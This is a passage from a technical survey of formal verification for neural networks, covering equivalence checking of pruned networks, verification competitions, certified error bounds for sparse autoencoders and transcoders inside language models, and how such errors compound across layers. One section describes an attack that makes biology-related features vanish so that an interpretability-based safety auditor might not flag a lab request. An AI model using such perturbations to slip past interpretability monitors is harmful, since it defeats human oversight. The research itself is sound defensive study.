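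For top-1 equivalence, tracking differences doesn't help. On the pruned digit networks, VeryDiff proved 885 cases with the third zonotope and 895 without it. Suppose the verifier has proved that g's lead of one class over another is never more than 0.3 smaller than f's. If f leads by 0.5, g must lead by at least 0.2 and makes the same choice. But top-1 equivalence also covers inputs on which f leads by almost nothing, where the bound allows g's lead to be as low as about −0.3. A bound on the difference helps only if the property excludes such inputs. For the particle jets, Teuber and colleagues therefore restricted the check to inputs on which the original network is confident.

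The largest networks in these experiments had 3,072 ReLU units. On a property that NeuroDiff can also check, VeryDiff proved 457 digit cases, while NeuroDiff proved 410, and the median speedup was 4.5. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2025) write in the conference version of *Revisiting Differential Verification* that realistic applications will need further speedups.

These proofs also treat arithmetic as exact. As of 2024, Teuber and colleagues knew of no general tool for equivalence checking whose developers had shown that its proofs account for rounding.

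### The scale of the verification competitions

Verifiers for single networks have competed every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. α,β-CROWN won in both 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The number of ranked tools grew from seven in 2025 to thirteen in 2026. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months, mostly with the AI model Claude Opus 4.8, came second in 2026.

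The largest network in both years was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but its inclusion doesn't mean that any tool solved the hardest questions about it. Parameter counts are also a poor measure of difficulty, since some questions about this classifier let only one pixel vary, while others let all 150,528 input values vary. One benchmark consists of two much smaller transformers for image classification, each with about 70,000 parameters and two or three layers. Their designers replaced the usual normalization step with a simpler one to make verification more manageable.

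Almost all the questions concern one network, for example whether small changes to an image can alter its classification. In 2026 the organisers introduced a file format that can describe several networks in one question, so checking equivalence no longer requires a difference network. One of the new benchmarks, isomorphic_acasxu, probably uses this format to compare collision-avoidance networks of the same shape. Standard networks of this kind have about 13,000 parameters, roughly a ten-thousandth the size of the image classifier.

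The organisers also changed how they check counterexamples. Earlier rules allowed a counterexample to miss the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it with an input slightly outside the region, and both answers would count as correct. The input must now lie exactly within the region. If the output misses the violation threshold by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result no longer counts against a tool that reported a proof. An equivalence check needs a similar rule whenever the true difference is very close to δ.

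### Copies and independently trained replacements

Pruned and quantized copies suit differential verification because they keep the original's neurons. Rounding a weight changes it slightly, and removing a neuron amounts to setting its weights to zero, while the remaining neurons still match their counterparts in the original. *CEG4N* (Matos, Bessa and colleagues, 2022) uses equivalence checks to choose the rounding. A search program proposes how many bits to use in each layer, and a verifier checks top-1 equivalence with the original. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the search program must avoid it in its next proposal. As with CompCert's graph colouring, the search program does not have to be trusted. The largest networks in the experiments had 300 ReLU units.

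Teuber and colleagues measured how much the difference zonotope speeds up VeryDiff on small networks that classify rice grains. The median speedup was more than 100-fold when the absolute weight differences between the two networks added up to less than 20, and it declined as the differences grew. It was also lower for networks with four hidden layers than for those with two.

Matching the neurons is as important as having similar weights. If g in the earlier example listed its two neurons in the opposite order, it would still be the same function, but a verifier that pairs neurons by position would compare ReLU(x) with ReLU(−x − 0.1), and ReLU(−x) with ReLU(x). With intervals for these differences, the layer formula would give a bound of 2.09 instead of 0.19, which is looser than the bound of 2 from bounding each network separately.

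Reordering the neurons would solve the problem here, but not for a transcoder, whose features usually outnumber the MLP's neurons and have no direct counterparts among them. VeryDiff can still soundly compare layers of different widths by padding the narrower one with neurons that always output zero. But a feature paired with a padding neuron differs from it by the feature's entire activation, and the weights in the other pairs are unrelated. W₁ − W₂ is then about as large as the weights themselves, so the verifier has no small difference to track.

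When the neurons of the two networks don't match, a verifier has to bound both networks, either separately or as one difference network, and split the input region where the bounds are too loose. The bounding errors at unstable ReLU units no longer cancel between the networks. But a transcoder and the MLP layer it replaces each have only one hidden layer, so these errors can't accumulate over many layers.

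## Certified error bounds for replacement networks inside language models

In September 2026, Ladner and Althoff published the first formal bounds on how much replacement models inside real language models can differ from the layers they replace. They attacked SAEs and transcoders from five models (GPT-2, Llama 3.2 1B, R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B), then tried to prove bounds on the error such attacks could cause. The proofs cover SAEs from all five models, but transcoders only from GPT-2.

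For a transcoder, δ-equivalence compares its output with that of the MLP layer. An SAE has no layer to imitate, because its job is to return the vector it receives, so the condition becomes

|xᵢ − SAE(x)ᵢ| ≤ δ for every coordinate i and every x in the region

Most of their results bound how accurately a sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs an activation, but do not show how the model computed it.

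### A box around the paraphrases of one sentence

Ladner and Althoff took 1,000 sentences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, and kept 200 for testing. In each sentence, they chose the content word with the most dictionary senses as the target and rephrased only the text before it, because later words can't affect the activation at that position. For a minor change they replaced one word with a synonym, for a medium change they replaced every content word before the target, and for a major change they had a language model rewrite the sentence.

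They ran all the variants through the model and recorded the residual stream at the target word. For each coordinate, they took the range from the smallest to the largest recorded value. Together these ranges form a box, which is the input region for that sentence and layer. If two variants gave the vectors (1, 4) and (2, 3), the box would run from 1 to 2 in the first coordinate and from 3 to 4 in the second. It would also contain (2, 4), which neither variant produced.

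In principle, a verifier could start with the convex sets of synonym vectors at the model's input and carry the region forward to the layer in question, but the enclosures become too loose as they pass through the attention and MLP layers. The certificate therefore covers the variants that Ladner and Althoff ran and any other text whose activation falls inside the box, but not every possible paraphrase.

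### Collapsing the wide layer

To compare a transcoder with its MLP layer, the verifier bounds the difference network MLP(x) − TC(x). The transcoder's width makes this difficult. GPT-2's activations have 768 coordinates, but its transcoders have 24,576 features. A zonotope for the hidden layer would need one direction for each input coordinate and one for each feature. Each direction has 24,576 entries, so the zonotope would contain about 620 million numbers.

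Ladner and Althoff avoid building it. For a box, simple interval arithmetic gives the exact range of each feature's input zᵢ. From that range, the verifier finds a slope mᵢ and an offset tᵢ such that

ReLU(zᵢ) = mᵢzᵢ + tᵢ + eᵢ

where the error eᵢ lies in a known interval. Substituting this into the transcoder's formula gives

TC(x) = D·diag(m)·E·x + D·(diag(m)·b + t + e) + c

where diag(m) is the matrix with the slopes on its diagonal. The product D·diag(m)·E has only 768 rows and 768 columns, so the verifier can multiply it out and forget the wide layer. This takes about 32 times less time and memory than the direct method. The MLP layer is much narrower, so the verifier encloses it in the usual way, and then subtracts one matrix from the other. Whatever the two networks have in common as linear functions of x cancels.

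The error terms don't cancel. Consider an SAE with two features that copies a single number perfectly:

SAE(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x

On the box from −1 to 1, both features can be on or off. The verifier replaces ReLU(x) with 0.5x + 0.25 and ReLU(−x) with −0.5x + 0.25, each with an error of up to 0.25. The linear parts combine to give x, but the two error bounds add up to 0.5, so the verifier can only certify δ = 0.5, even though the true error is zero. On the box from 0.2 to 1, one feature is always on and the other always off, so the certified bound is also zero.

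Ladner and Althoff checked the mathematics of these extra steps in Lean, a proof assistant. The results still depend on the correctness of CORA, the MATLAB toolbox that carries out the verification.

### Bracketing the true error

Let δ* be the largest error anywhere in the box. Ladner and Althoff compute a lower and an upper bound on δ*. They find the lower bound by using gradient ascent to search the box for points with large error, taking 200 steps from each of four starting points. Any error they find occurs at an actual point in the box, so δ* is at least that large.

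To find the upper bound, they first use the verifier to try to prove a bound of δ = 100, or start higher if attacks on that layer have already found large errors. If the proof succeeds, they halve δ. If the verifier finds a counterexample or reaches its ten-second limit, they double it. Once one value has succeeded and a smaller one has failed, they try the geometric mean of the two. They stop after 12 attempts. The median time was about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop with a graphics card.

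### What the bounds mean for GPT-2

The most detailed results are for the SAE at layer 6 of GPT-2. Besides the paraphrase boxes, Ladner and Althoff tested boxes with the same radius ε in every coordinate. For comparison, two real activations at this layer are 81.59 apart on average, or about 2.9 per coordinate, according to *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024).

This also gives a baseline. Suppose an SAE ignored its input and always returned the average activation. Its error in the worst coordinate can't exceed the distance between the two vectors, so on average it would be at most about 82, plus the radius of the box. A certified bound well above 82 is therefore no better than the bound for an SAE that does nothing. (The comparison is rough, because the two papers used different text.)

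- At ε = 0.01, the median certified bound is 10.98. This is informative, but weak. The corners of the box are only 0.28 from its centre, a tiny fraction of the distance between two activations, and yet the permitted error is almost four times the typical difference in a coordinate.
- At ε = 0.1, the median is 320, about four times the limit for the SAE that does nothing.
- At ε = 0.5, it is 51,200. GPT-2 does have a few coordinates with extreme values, but *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) cites a maximum of about 3,000, near the end of the model. A bound of 51,200 rules out nothing of interest.

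The last figure is probably also an artefact of the search. It equals 100 doubled nine times, and at least three quarters of the test sentences have exactly this bound. The best provable value may be much lower.

The paraphrase boxes at this layer have a median radius of 0.69, so the informative result at radius 0.01 covers a region far smaller than the one that matters. The median bound on these boxes is about 500, judging from the figures for retrained SAEs. The bounds are lower than 51,200 presumably because only the widest coordinate of each box reaches the stated radius.

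This SAE is good by the usual measures. Ladner and Althoff attribute it to OpenAI, but its size and position match those of one that Joseph Bloom released in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, as the configuration listed in Neuronpedia's *6-RES-JB* confirms. On ordinary text, Bloom's SAE explains 93.9% of the variance with about 50 active features. Replacing the real activation with its output raises GPT-2's prediction loss only from 3.3 to 3.44.

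### Loose proofs and real disagreement

A large certified bound may mean that the SAE is inaccurate or that the proof is loose. At layer 6, the bound is large at least partly because the proof is loose. On average, 74 features are active at the original activation, but 8,433 are active somewhere in the paraphrase box. More than 8,300 features can therefore switch on or off, and each contributes an error term like those in the two-feature example. The proof has to allow for all these error terms pointing in the worst direction at once.

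Comparing the certified bound with the error found by the attack shows how much of the bound could be looseness. The clearest figures are for layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, whose SAE uses a *TopK* rule, which keeps the 32 most strongly activated of 131,072 features and sets the rest to zero. Over a box, the verifier can sort the features into those that always make the top 32, those that never do, and those that might. Which of the undecided features are on can vary, but their number is fixed, so for each output coordinate the verifier adds up only that many of the largest possible contributions. Without this limit, the bound would include contributions from thousands of features that can't all be on together.

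| Paraphrases | Undecided features | Largest error found by attack (median) | Certified bound (median) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 5,336 | 0.055 | 0.225 | 4 |
| Medium | 100,559 | 0.097 | 0.727 | 7 |
| Major | 131,037 | 0.187 | 1.935 | 10 |

From minor to major changes, the error the attack found roughly triples, while the certified bound grows almost ninefold. Most of the increase in the bound could therefore come from a looser proof rather than a larger actual error, though a stronger attack might find larger errors and narrow the gap.

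The Gemma SAEs pose a different problem because they use JumpReLU units, whose output jumps at a threshold. If a unit has a threshold of 2 and its input can be 1.99 or 2.01 within the box, its output can be 0 or about 2, and the enclosure has to span that jump however small the box is. Some of this is real error. The original activation varies smoothly, so an SAE whose output jumps must be wrong on at least one side of the threshold. But the proof also has to assume that many units jump in the worst combination. Ladner and Althoff found a wider gap between attack and proof for these SAEs than for GPT-2's transcoders. In Gemma 2 2B, the thresholds also tend to rise in later layers, which makes the enclosures worse there.

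### Growth with depth

In all five families, the certified bounds grow with depth. For GPT-2's SAEs, the median bound is below 1 at layer 1 and about 500 at layer 6. Ladner and Althoff conclude that the replacement models become less faithful to the layers' outputs, possibly so much that their features no longer allow a meaningful interpretation. They point out that the errors found by attack also grow, so the trend isn't just due to a weakness of the verifier.

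That is a fair argument against looseness, but δ is an absolute distance, and activations grow from layer to layer. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual Stream Norms Grow Exponentially over the Forward Pass*, found that in GPT-2 Small they grow faster than exponentially. An SAE with the same relative error at every layer would therefore have a rising δ. The same problem affects comparisons between models. Ladner and Althoff describe the SAE for R1-Distill-Qwen as ten times less faithful than Llama's, but the two models' activations may differ in size.

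Scale is probably not the only cause, since relative measures get worse too. The share of variance that Bloom's SAEs leave unexplained rises from 1.6% at layer 1 to 6.1% at layer 6 and 8.9% at layer 10. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how closely a transcoder's response to small input changes matches the MLP layer's response in direction, ignoring size. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than a simple baseline that keeps only the MLP's most active neurons.

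A large error in a late layer may harm the model's output no more than a smaller error in an early layer, because fewer layers remain to amplify it. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) uses an SAE to derive a statistical guarantee on a language model's average prediction loss. Later layers were easier to certify than early ones in Llama-3-8B, partly because of this reduced amplification, but depth made little difference in GPT-2 Small.

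### Training for a tighter bound

If standard training leaves the worst case uncontrolled, an obvious remedy is to include it in the training objective. *Verification-aware training* computes an enclosure of the error during training and penalises its size:

loss = (1 − τ) · reconstruction error + τ · size of the enclosure

Ladner and Althoff set τ to 0.1 and retrained the layer-6 SAE on 600 sentences. On the paraphrase boxes, this reduced the median certified bound by about 90%, to roughly 50, but a quarter of the sentences still had bounds above 870. They also express the improvement as a 10⁷⁷⁹-fold reduction in volume. This isn't additional evidence, because in 768 dimensions any tenfold reduction in δ shrinks the volume by a factor of 10⁷⁶⁸.

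For comparison, they tried adversarial training, which adds points found by attack to the training data. These are the median certified bounds for boxes of uniform radius:

| Radius ε | Original SAE | Adversarial training | Verification-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.98 | 30.22 | 30.38 |
| 0.05 | 67.71 | 40.59 | 40.26 |
| 0.1 | 320.36 | 173.97 | 94.60 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 25,600 | 18,102 |

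Verification-aware training is clearly better than adversarial training at the two larger radii, and it kept the bounds small across GPT-2's layers where adversarial training did not. But at the smallest radius, both methods made the bound almost three times worse. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The results for individual sentences support this explanation. After verification-aware training, half of the sentences have bounds between 28.6 and 32.3 at ε = 0.01, and none is below 23.9. The error can vary little within such a small box, so the retrained SAE is probably quite inaccurate even at the original activation.

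Its loss of accuracy is hard to determine because Ladner and Althoff give no figure for the original SAE. They acknowledge that reconstruction "suffers slightly" and report a mean squared error of 16.0 on unmodified sentences. If the mean squared error is averaged over coordinates, as is usual, the typical error is 4 per coordinate. That would be more than the 2.9 by which two unrelated activations differ, so the loss would not be slight.

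They also tried training only a small correction to the SAE's weights. Doubling the correction's rank from 16 to 32 improved the median bound from 135.8 to 60.6 but raised the reconstruction error from 122.8 to 766.2. A developer who compared only the certified bounds would have chosen the SAE that reconstructs ordinary activations much less accurately.

The retrained SAE has 13.9 active features per token, down from 74.4. Ladner and Althoff count this as a gain in interpretability, but it could equally be a reason for the poorer reconstruction. A bound of 50 may not even beat the SAE that does nothing, whose worst-coordinate error could be well below the limit of 82.

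### Which features stay on top

Researchers base interpretations on the most active features, so Ladner and Althoff also tested whether those features stay the most active after a paraphrase. They compared the top 20 before and after using the *Jaccard index*, which is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. In the worst layer of GPT-2, their attack reduced the index for SAEs to 0.27 with minor changes, so about 8 or 9 of the 20 features remained. With major changes it fell to 0.05, or about two features. The index for GPT-2's transcoders stayed higher, at 0.70 with minor changes and 0.38 with major ones.

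An attack can only show that the overlap may fall this far. A guarantee needs a lower bound, and the feature ranges from the δ proof provide one. A feature is certain to stay in the top K if fewer than K others can reach its lowest possible value. Take K = 2 and four features with these ranges:

| Feature | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 8 |
| B | 3 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 1 |

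Only B can reach A's minimum of 6, so A always stays in the top two. Both A and C can reach B's minimum of 3, so B might drop out. The check is conservative because it compares B's lowest value with C's highest, even if no activation produces both.

For the GPT-2 SAE at layer 6, only two or three of the top 20 features are guaranteed to stay, even after retraining. The SAE may not be at fault, because an accurate SAE should show different features if a paraphrase changes what the model represents. GPT-2 changed its predicted next token for 21% of the minor paraphrases, so its internal state evidently shifts.

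Stability is also worthless without accuracy. Ladner and Althoff note that an SAE that always activated the same features would have a perfect Jaccard index and reveal nothing. They therefore want a small δ first, and argue that any instability that remains after that probably comes from the model. The reasoning is sound, but it doesn't apply here because a δ of about 50 is too large.

### Points that no sentence produces

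A more basic difficulty is that most points in the box don't correspond to any text, because they mix the coordinates of different paraphrases. A certified upper bound still holds for the real sentences inside the box, but an error found by attack may not occur on any sentence.

This weakens the paper's most striking example, in which someone asks Gemma 2 2B how to "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment. At the word "culture", four of the eight most active SAE features concern biology, including mould growth and cell biology, and a safety auditor who saw them might block the request. After the attack, all four are gone. The appendix shows that swapping in a synonym (such as "somebody" for "someone") only helped to define the region, although Ladner and Althoff present the swap as the cause. The features disappear at a point that a gradient search found inside the region, and the paper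 gives no sentence that produces that point.

No published reply to the paper seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Another group at the same university published work in the same month that is relevant to the choice of region. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies the attention heads of the original model rather than a replacement, and tries to prove that a head keeps attending most strongly to the same token throughout a box around the input embeddings.

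The paper proves this for 70.2% of cases in GPT-2's first layer at ε = 0.001. An attack broke all but 72.7% of cases, so the proofs cover nearly all the cases they could. Earlier researchers had classified two heads as doing the same job, finding an earlier copy of a repeated word, but at ε = 0.0005 one head passed on all 60 test prompts and the other on only one. Beyond the first layer, the method relies on an error term that is estimated by sampling and then multiplied by a safety factor. The paper calls all its results sound, but only the first-layer results are sound in the strict sense.

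Zhang and colleagues also compared their boxes with real changes to the text. Boxes with radii of 0.001 to 0.002 contain no sentence except the original, because those radii are only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest token swap. The paraphrase boxes do contain real alternatives, but they also contain a vast number of mixtures that no real text could produce.

For BERT-tiny, a small model, Zhang and colleagues used a region in between. They took five paraphrases of a sentence and allowed only combinations of their differences from the average, which gives the region five directions of variation, compared with 768 for a box in GPT-2. A region like this would probably suit SAEs too. Far fewer features would be undecided, and the collapsed matrix requires only the range of each feature, which is just as easy to compute for this shape.

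### What a small error can hide

Even a tight bound on a realistic region would not prove that the replacement model represents everything that matters. If a dangerous concept changes each coordinate of the activation by at most 0.5, an SAE with δ = 1 could omit it completely and still pass. Ladner and Althoff acknowledge this, and suggest that an error that stays large despite training is a sign of missing features, in which case developers could add more.

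The size of an error is also a poor guide to its effect. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) summarises a dispute about SAE reconstruction errors. Gurnee found that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changed the model's predictions more than replacing it with a random vector at the same distance from the original. Lee and Heimersheim later found that the effect was not unusually large compared with more realistic baselines. Under either finding, errors of equal size can have quite different effects, and δ does not distinguish between them.

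## From single layers to the whole model

A bound on one layer's error does not determine how large that error will be when it reaches the prediction. Attribution graphs usually span every layer, so researchers who rely on them need a bound for the complete replacement model. Proofs that individual layers match exactly can be combined into a proof for the whole model with almost no extra work. Approximate proofs can also be combined, but the resulting bound may be too loose to be useful.

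### How errors add up

CompCert's passes combine into a correct compiler because each one preserves the program's meaning exactly, so no error reaches the next pass. A transcoder, however, gives the next layer a slightly wrong input. That layer transforms the error, perhaps enlarging it, and then adds its own.

To bound the total, let hₖ be the original's activations after layer k, at all token positions, and ĥₖ the replacement model's. Let fₖ be the original layer, including attention, and gₖ the same layer with a transcoder in place of the MLP. Distance means the largest difference in any coordinate. The bound needs two numbers for each layer:

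- δₖ, the most that gₖ and fₖ can differ on the same input
- Lₖ, the most that fₖ can stretch the distance between two inputs, known as its *Lipschitz constant*

The trick is to insert fₖ(ĥₖ₋₁), which is what the original layer would do with the replacement model's input:

hₖ − ĥₖ = [fₖ(hₖ₋₁) − fₖ(ĥₖ₋₁)] + [fₖ(ĥₖ₋₁) − gₖ(ĥₖ₋₁)]

The first bracket is the old error after passing through the layer, so it is at most Lₖ times as large as before. The second is the new error, which is at most δₖ. If eₖ is the error after layer k, then

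eₖ ≤ Lₖ·eₖ₋₁ + δₖ

Both models start from the same text, so e₀ = 0. After three layers, the error is at most L₃L₂δ₁ + L₃δ₂ + δ₃. After n layers,

eₙ ≤ Σₖ δₖ · (Lₖ₊₁ · Lₖ₊₂ · … · Lₙ)

Numerical analysts use the same argument to bound the error of step-by-step solutions to differential equations.

For 12 layers that each have δ = 0.1, the result depends almost entirely on L:

| L for every layer | Bound on the total error | Share due to layer 1 |
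|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.02% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 8% |
| 1.1 | 2.1 | 13% |
| 2 | 409.5 | 50% |

It is hard to prove that a transformer layer stretches distances by a factor below 1. Each layer adds its update to its input, so if the update stretches distances by a factor of up to M, the simplest bound for the whole layer is 1 + M, which is never below 1.

When L is above 1, early errors matter most, because more layers can amplify them. In real replacement models, the error varies by layer. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders for the 36-layer Qwen3-8B. With ten active features per layer, the transcoders left 5% to 12% of the variance unexplained in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last. The researchers then let the transcoder distribute the same total number of features freely across layers. It moved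 features from the last layers to the middle, which reduced the error in 27 layers and increased it in the last nine. Based on the formula, this probably benefits the model as a whole, since few layers remain to amplify the late errors.

Attribution methods don't currently include a calculation of this kind. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that no bound on a transcoder's error carries over to the attributions between its features.

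### The replacement model's own activations

The second bracket in the derivation compares fₖ and gₖ at ĥₖ₋₁, so the bound δₖ has to hold on the activations that the replacement model produces. Proving it only around the original model's activations isn't enough.

Suppose the original's activations after layer 1 always lie between 0 and 1, and a verifier proves that the transcoder at layer 2 is accurate to within 0.1 on that range. If the replacement for layer 1 can be wrong by 0.1, it may output 1.1, where the proof doesn't apply. The verifier then has to bound the layer 2 error over the range from −0.1 to 1.1. This bound, δ₂, may be larger than before, which widens the range for layer 3, and so on.

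With current bounds, this feedback immediately makes the certified error too large to be useful. For GPT-2's SAE at layer 6, Ladner and Althoff certified a median error of 320 on boxes of radius 0.1. If the earlier replacements could cause an error of 0.1 in each coordinate, the certified error after this one would be at least 320 for a typical sentence. Two unrelated activations differ by only about 2.9 per coordinate, so the next layer's box would have to cover practically everything the model can represent.

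The proof also works with gₖ(hₖ₋₁) as the inserted term. Then δₖ only has to hold on the original model's activations, but Lₖ has to bound how much the *replacement* layer stretches distances. In general, no such Lₖ exists for JumpReLU and TopK transcoders, because their outputs can jump.

### What happens when several layers are replaced

The formula gives a worst case, and measured errors grow much more slowly. Bushnaq and colleagues trained a separate transcoder for each MLP in a four-layer language model, leaving the rest of the model unchanged during training. Replacing one MLP raised the prediction loss by 0.13 to 0.19. Replacing all four raised it by 0.56 to 0.99, or roughly four to five times as much, so the errors did slightly more than add up. (Loss isn't a distance, so this is only a rough comparison with the formula.)

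They also trained all four transcoders together, in two versions. In one, each transcoder was trained on the original model's activations. These transcoders raised the loss by as little as 0.18 when tested on the same kind of input, but by 2.9 to 3.5 when each received the output of the replaced layers below it. The latter increase more than doubled the original model's loss of 2.71. This is an example of the missed condition, because the transcoders were accurate on the original model's activations but not on those produced by the replaced layers.

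In the other version, the transcoders trained with each other's errors present. The loss rose by as little as 0.32 when errors could propagate, but by 1.6 to 2.2 when the transcoders received clean inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for errors in earlier layers instead of just copying their own MLPs. A layer-by-layer proof would suit such a model poorly, because the model's outputs may be close to the original's even though δₖ is large at every layer, and the formula doesn't account for errors that cancel.

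Errors also compounded when Ameisen and colleagues slightly changed the activations of an original model and its local replacement model. The effects in the two models diverged gradually in direction but severely in size, and the divergence in size was worse with larger transcoders. Ordinary transcoders had less error than cross-layer transcoders after one layer, but their error grew slightly faster over several layers.

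They suspect that the sizes diverge because the local replacement model keeps the normalization denominators fixed. In the original model, a larger activation also increases the denominator, which partly offsets the change. The experiment kept attention patterns fixed in both models, so it doesn't include errors from the two models attending to different words.

### Attention and normalization

The formula needs a finite L for every layer, and attention doesn't have one. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that standard attention can stretch distances by any factor if its inputs are large enough.

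A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose a token with value q attends to two others with values s and −s. Attention gives them weights proportional to exp(q·s) and exp(−q·s), so the output is

s · tanh(q·s)

Near q = 0, the output changes by about s² times the change in q. Moving q from 0 to 0.01 changes the output by about 0.01 if s = 1, and by about 1 if s = 10. A larger s makes the weights more sensitive and increases the difference between the things being weighted.

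L is finite if the inputs are limited to a region, but it still depends on the length of the text. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) proves that for tokens of limited size, L grows at most in proportion to √n, where n is the number of tokens. In measurements on BERT and GPT-2, L grew like the fourth root of n on ordinary text and like √n on inputs constructed to be difficult. A text 16 times as long would therefore roughly double L in ordinary cases and quadruple it in the worst case. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, also treats attention as having only local bounds.

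Normalization helps with attention because it limits the size of the vectors that attention receives. But dividing a vector by its size can stretch small changes by a factor of about 1 divided by that size, so a small change to a vector of length 0.01 can grow about 100 times. A verifier therefore also needs a lower limit on the size of the activations.

Freezing both operations, as in the local replacement model, would remove the problem, but the bound would then apply to a version of the original model whose attention patterns can't change. It would not cover inputs on which the real model attends to different words.

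Another option is to train a transformer so that L stays small, but this has reduced accuracy. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025), a model with 145 million parameters and a proven L below 10 for the whole network predicted 21% of tokens in internet text correctly. Matching the 39.4% accuracy of an ordinary model required letting the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴.

The real model is surely far less sensitive than that. Multiplying the layers' constants assumes that every layer receives the error in the direction it amplifies most. Actual errors often point in directions that have little effect on later layers. This may be why the pruned neurons that Shabalin and Piotrowski tested matched the original's predictions better than transcoders did, despite a larger reconstruction error. But a proof can't assume that errors are harmless, so it needs a better way to track them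 than a single number per layer.

### Fitting each block's output into the next box

Ladner and Althoff propose such a method, which replaces the stretching factors with sets. It treats each layer, with its attention and MLP, as one block:

1. The first block's input region covers the vectors of the words and their synonyms.
2. Every later block gets a box that covers the activations recorded from paraphrases.
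3. For each block, a verifier computes an enclosure of everything the block can output from its box, and a bound δ for its SAE or transcoder.
4. The verifier checks that the enclosure fits inside the next block's box.

If every enclosure fits, no combination of synonyms can produce an activation outside the boxes, so all the δ bounds hold at once. The boxes serve the same purpose as the invariants in Pnueli's validator. The verifier needs to analyse only one block at a time.

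So far this is only a plan. Ladner and Althoff report that their boxes are still too small, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2. (The table they cite for this lists the sizes of the boxes but not of the enclosures, so readers can't check the figure.) They suggest four remedies:

- *Spend more computing time.* Verifiers can often compute a tighter enclosure, for example by splitting the box.
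- *Enlarge the next box.* This makes the next block's output larger too, so later boxes may also have to grow. It also weakens the δ bounds, often by more than the box grows. For the SAE at layer 6, going from a radius of 0.01 to 0.05 raised the median bound about sixfold.
- *Retrain parts of the model to be more robust.* The certificate would then apply to the retrained model and not to the one people already use, and the results for transformers with enforced bounds suggest that accuracy could suffer.
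- *Pass improvements on.* Once one block has a tighter output, the next box can shrink, which helps all the blocks after it.

The second remedy doesn't entirely remove the product of stretching factors. If each enclosure is twice as wide as the box it came from, the boxes have to double in width at every layer. The scheme works well only if the enclosures stay about as tight as the activations.

The scheme would also certify less than the formula requires, because the boxes contain the original's activations and each δ therefore applies only to a replacement that receives the original's input. To cover a replacement model that runs on its own activations, the verifier would have to widen each enclosure by δ before checking that it fits. Both models would then stay inside the same boxes, and their final activations could differ by at most the width of the last box. At layer 6, the median box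 has a radius of 0.69 and even the retrained SAE has a median δ of about 50, so the boxes would have to be at least 70 times as wide, rather than five times.

### Cross-layer transcoders

Everything so far assumes that each replacement depends only on the input of its own layer. A cross-layer transcoder's error at layer k depends on the inputs of layers 1 to k, because features from all of them contribute to the reconstruction. In the transcoder that Zhuo and colleagues trained, the last layer has on average only 0.9 active features of its own per token, so features from earlier layers must supply much of its output.

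The formula still holds if δₖ covers every sequence of inputs that the replacement model can produce up to layer k, but such a bound is much harder to prove. At layer 12 of GPT-2, the input would have 12 × 768 = 9,216 coordinates. Giving each layer its own box would be sound but very loose. Suppose layers 1 and 2 always receive the same number, between −1 and 1, and layer 2's MLP returns it unchanged. A cross-layer feature that copies the number from layer 1 then reproduces the MLP's output exactly. With separate boxes, the verifier has to allow for 1 at one layer and −1 at the other, so it can only certify that the error is at most 2.

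A verifier could restore the layer-by-layer structure by treating each block's contributions to later layers as part of its output. After layer 6 of GPT-2, it would have to track the residual stream and six vectors of pending contributions, or 5,376 numbers. This wouldn't work for the version that Zhuo and colleagues propose, which ranks the features of all layers together and keeps only the highest-scoring ones. A feature at layer 1 may be switched off because features at layer 36 score higher, so a verifier can't finish the first layer before processing the last. Ladner and Althoff leave cross-layer transcoders to future work.

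## Proofs built from a mechanistic interpretation

An interpretation can also help prove something about a network without comparing it to a second network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) works out how a small transformer solves its task, then uses that account to shorten a proof that the transformer itself gets the task right. The proof does not rely on the account being correct, and it uses worst-case bounds for anything the account leaves unexplained.

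### Accuracy bounds and proof length

The statement to prove is a lower bound b on average performance:

average of score(correct answer, M(x)) over inputs x drawn from D ≥ b

Here M is the network and D is a probability distribution over inputs. In the experiments, a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and all inputs are equally likely, so b is a lower bound on accuracy.

Each proof consists of a program C and a general argument. C takes a network's weights and returns a number b. The argument, written once, shows that b is at most the network's accuracy for any network with the same architecture. Running C on a particular network's weights completes the proof. The argument is short compared with the weights, so Gross and colleagues measure *proof length* by the number of arithmetic operations C performs. *Tightness* is b divided by the network's true accuracy.

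If C always returns 0, the proof is very short, but the bound is *vacuous*, meaning it rules nothing out. If C runs the network on every possible input, the bound is exact, but the proof is as long as it can sensibly be. A good interpretation should allow a fairly tight bound with a much shorter proof than this.

Researchers often test an interpretation by *ablation*. They overwrite the parts of the network that the interpretation doesn't explain, for example with zeros, and check whether the network still performs well. In a *worst-case ablation* ("pessimal" in the paper), the unexplained parts take whatever values would harm performance most. If the answer is still right, it must also be right with the real values.

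### How a transformer finds the largest of four numbers

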